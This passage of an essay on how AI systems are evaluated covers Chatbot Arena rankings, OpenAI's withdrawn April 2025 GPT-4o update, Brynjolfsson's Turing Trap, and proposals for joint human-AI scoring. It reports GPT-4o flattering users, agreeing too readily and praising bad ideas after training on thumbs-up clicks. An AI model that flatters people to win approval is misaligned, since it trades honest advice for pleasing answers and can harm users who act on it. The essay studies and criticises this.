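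This is a reasonable answer to the worry about luck, provided that enough new votes come in after the release. But it makes another worry more serious, because if the 27 versions really differ, the company is picking the one that voters like best, and they may like it for its style. Llama 4 showed how large that effect can be. A version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in April 2025, but the downloadable version later came 32nd. The Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The tuned version's ranking wasn't much help to anyone who wanted to know how capable the downloadable model was.

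### An update that people liked

A related problem reached a far larger audience on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's published explanation, the company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click under an answer. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the usual benchmarks, and the users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

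Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to clicks and scores, which looked good, and released it. The company later called that the wrong decision. Koch and Peterson describe the same trade-off over a longer period, in a field that relies on quick measurements and has less use for slower judgements it can't put in a table.

People may click thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it's pleasant to hear. Someone who asks whether to invest her savings in a friend's restaurant might enjoy an encouraging reply but regret following it a year later. A test that records only her click can't distinguish good advice from flattery. OpenAI said it would start blocking releases over problems like this, even without quantitative evidence of them.

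### Replacing imitation as the goal

Some critics think human-like behaviour is the wrong goal, however well it is measured. Hayes and Ford warned in 1995 that imitating people was a poor aim for research. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson added an economic argument. He argued that a machine that does a worker's job can replace that worker, who then loses bargaining power, while wealth and influence move to the machine's owner. Workers tend to become more valuable when a machine does what people can't, because they can use it to do new things.

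Brynjolfsson illustrates the second point with Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics and no need to work. But they would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody there was making them.

The argument works better for society as a whole than for individual workers. A machine can replace people without resembling them. Electronic calculators, for example, replaced the clerks who added up columns of figures. A human-like machine can also be a good assistant, for example to someone practising a foreign language. Brynjolfsson puts only part of the blame on researchers. He also points out that businesses find it easier to substitute a machine for a person than to redesign the work, and that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Changing the benchmarks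 would not remove those incentives.

In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations, which would score a person and an AI system working together (the name is unrelated to the Centaur model that predicts people's choices). Suppose one system solves 80 per cent of a set of problems alone and another solves 75 per cent. The first gives no sign of when it's wrong, so a person working with it also gets 80 per cent. The second indicates when it is uncertain, so the person can correct some of its mistakes and they reach 88 per cent together. An ordinary benchmark would rank the first system higher, and its developer would have no reason to make it indicate uncertainty.

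Tests that score a person and an AI system together are slow and expensive because they need new people each time, and the results depend on who those people are. Human judgement also limits these tests. If a person doesn't understand one of the system's abilities, she may ignore its best suggestions, and the joint score won't reflect them. Joint scores are therefore good for drawing attention to abilities that help people, but they tend to miss those that people can't yet use.

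In August 2026 *Science* published a broader proposal by Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the University of Cambridge, says they believe that the Turing test still influences how people talk about general intelligence and superintelligence, although researchers stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors suggest judging AI from three standpoints:

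- Diversity means asking whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, without placing every system on one ladder that leads to human level and beyond.
- Partnership means asking whether people can do more with the system, including in the long run. A student who writes better essays with an AI's help may be losing the ability to write one alone.
- Systemicity means asking whether using the system benefits society overall, and not only the person using it.

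Diversity comes closest to the question of different kinds of intelligence because it removes the assumption that an unusual profile is a defective human one. But someone still has to name a role before anyone can ask which profile suits it, and people mostly name roles that already exist.

A test of partnership would address the problem with GPT-4o, since flattery looks much worse after six months than after one conversation. Systemicity is the hardest to test, because two people who agree on all of a system's effects may still disagree about whether those effects are good. Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that people have to work out together what should count as safe, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, which doesn't depend on who is asking. A leaderboard would hide that disagreement, because choosing its scoring rule means choosing one answer.

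### In defence of asking what people want

Testers should keep caring about human needs, which are the obvious thing for most tests to track because people use these systems, pay for them and suffer when they fail. DARPA's first contest measured whether a program could transcribe speech, which is useful however the program does it. Such practical benchmarks have also served the field better than expected. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". They seemed likely to fail because researchers put the test questions on the internet for everyone to use, whereas statisticians advise locking them away.

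A similar argument supports Chatbot Arena. Its visitors ask what they want to know, including questions an exam designer might never have thought of. The person who asked is best placed to judge whether a reply was clear and answered the question. Even a preference for short lists over long paragraphs is something developers should know about their users.

Evaluators go wrong when they treat what people need, what they prefer and what they can do as the same thing. A patient who needs to know whether she is likely to have a heart attack may prefer a reassuring answer, and a vote would then favour the program that gives one. A comparison with doctors would leave out retinal photographs if doctors can't see the risk in them. Checking predictions against what later happens to patients avoids both mistakes. It still serves people's needs, and it might reveal an ability that people lack.

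An evaluation of heart attack prediction works only because somebody already knew that patients need such predictions. Some abilities exist before anyone knows of a need for them. In the 1990s, a buyer who wanted to play games was right to judge a graphics card by how well it drew them. Almost nobody would have been interested in testing how useful the card was for training neural networks, although twenty years later that ability mattered most.
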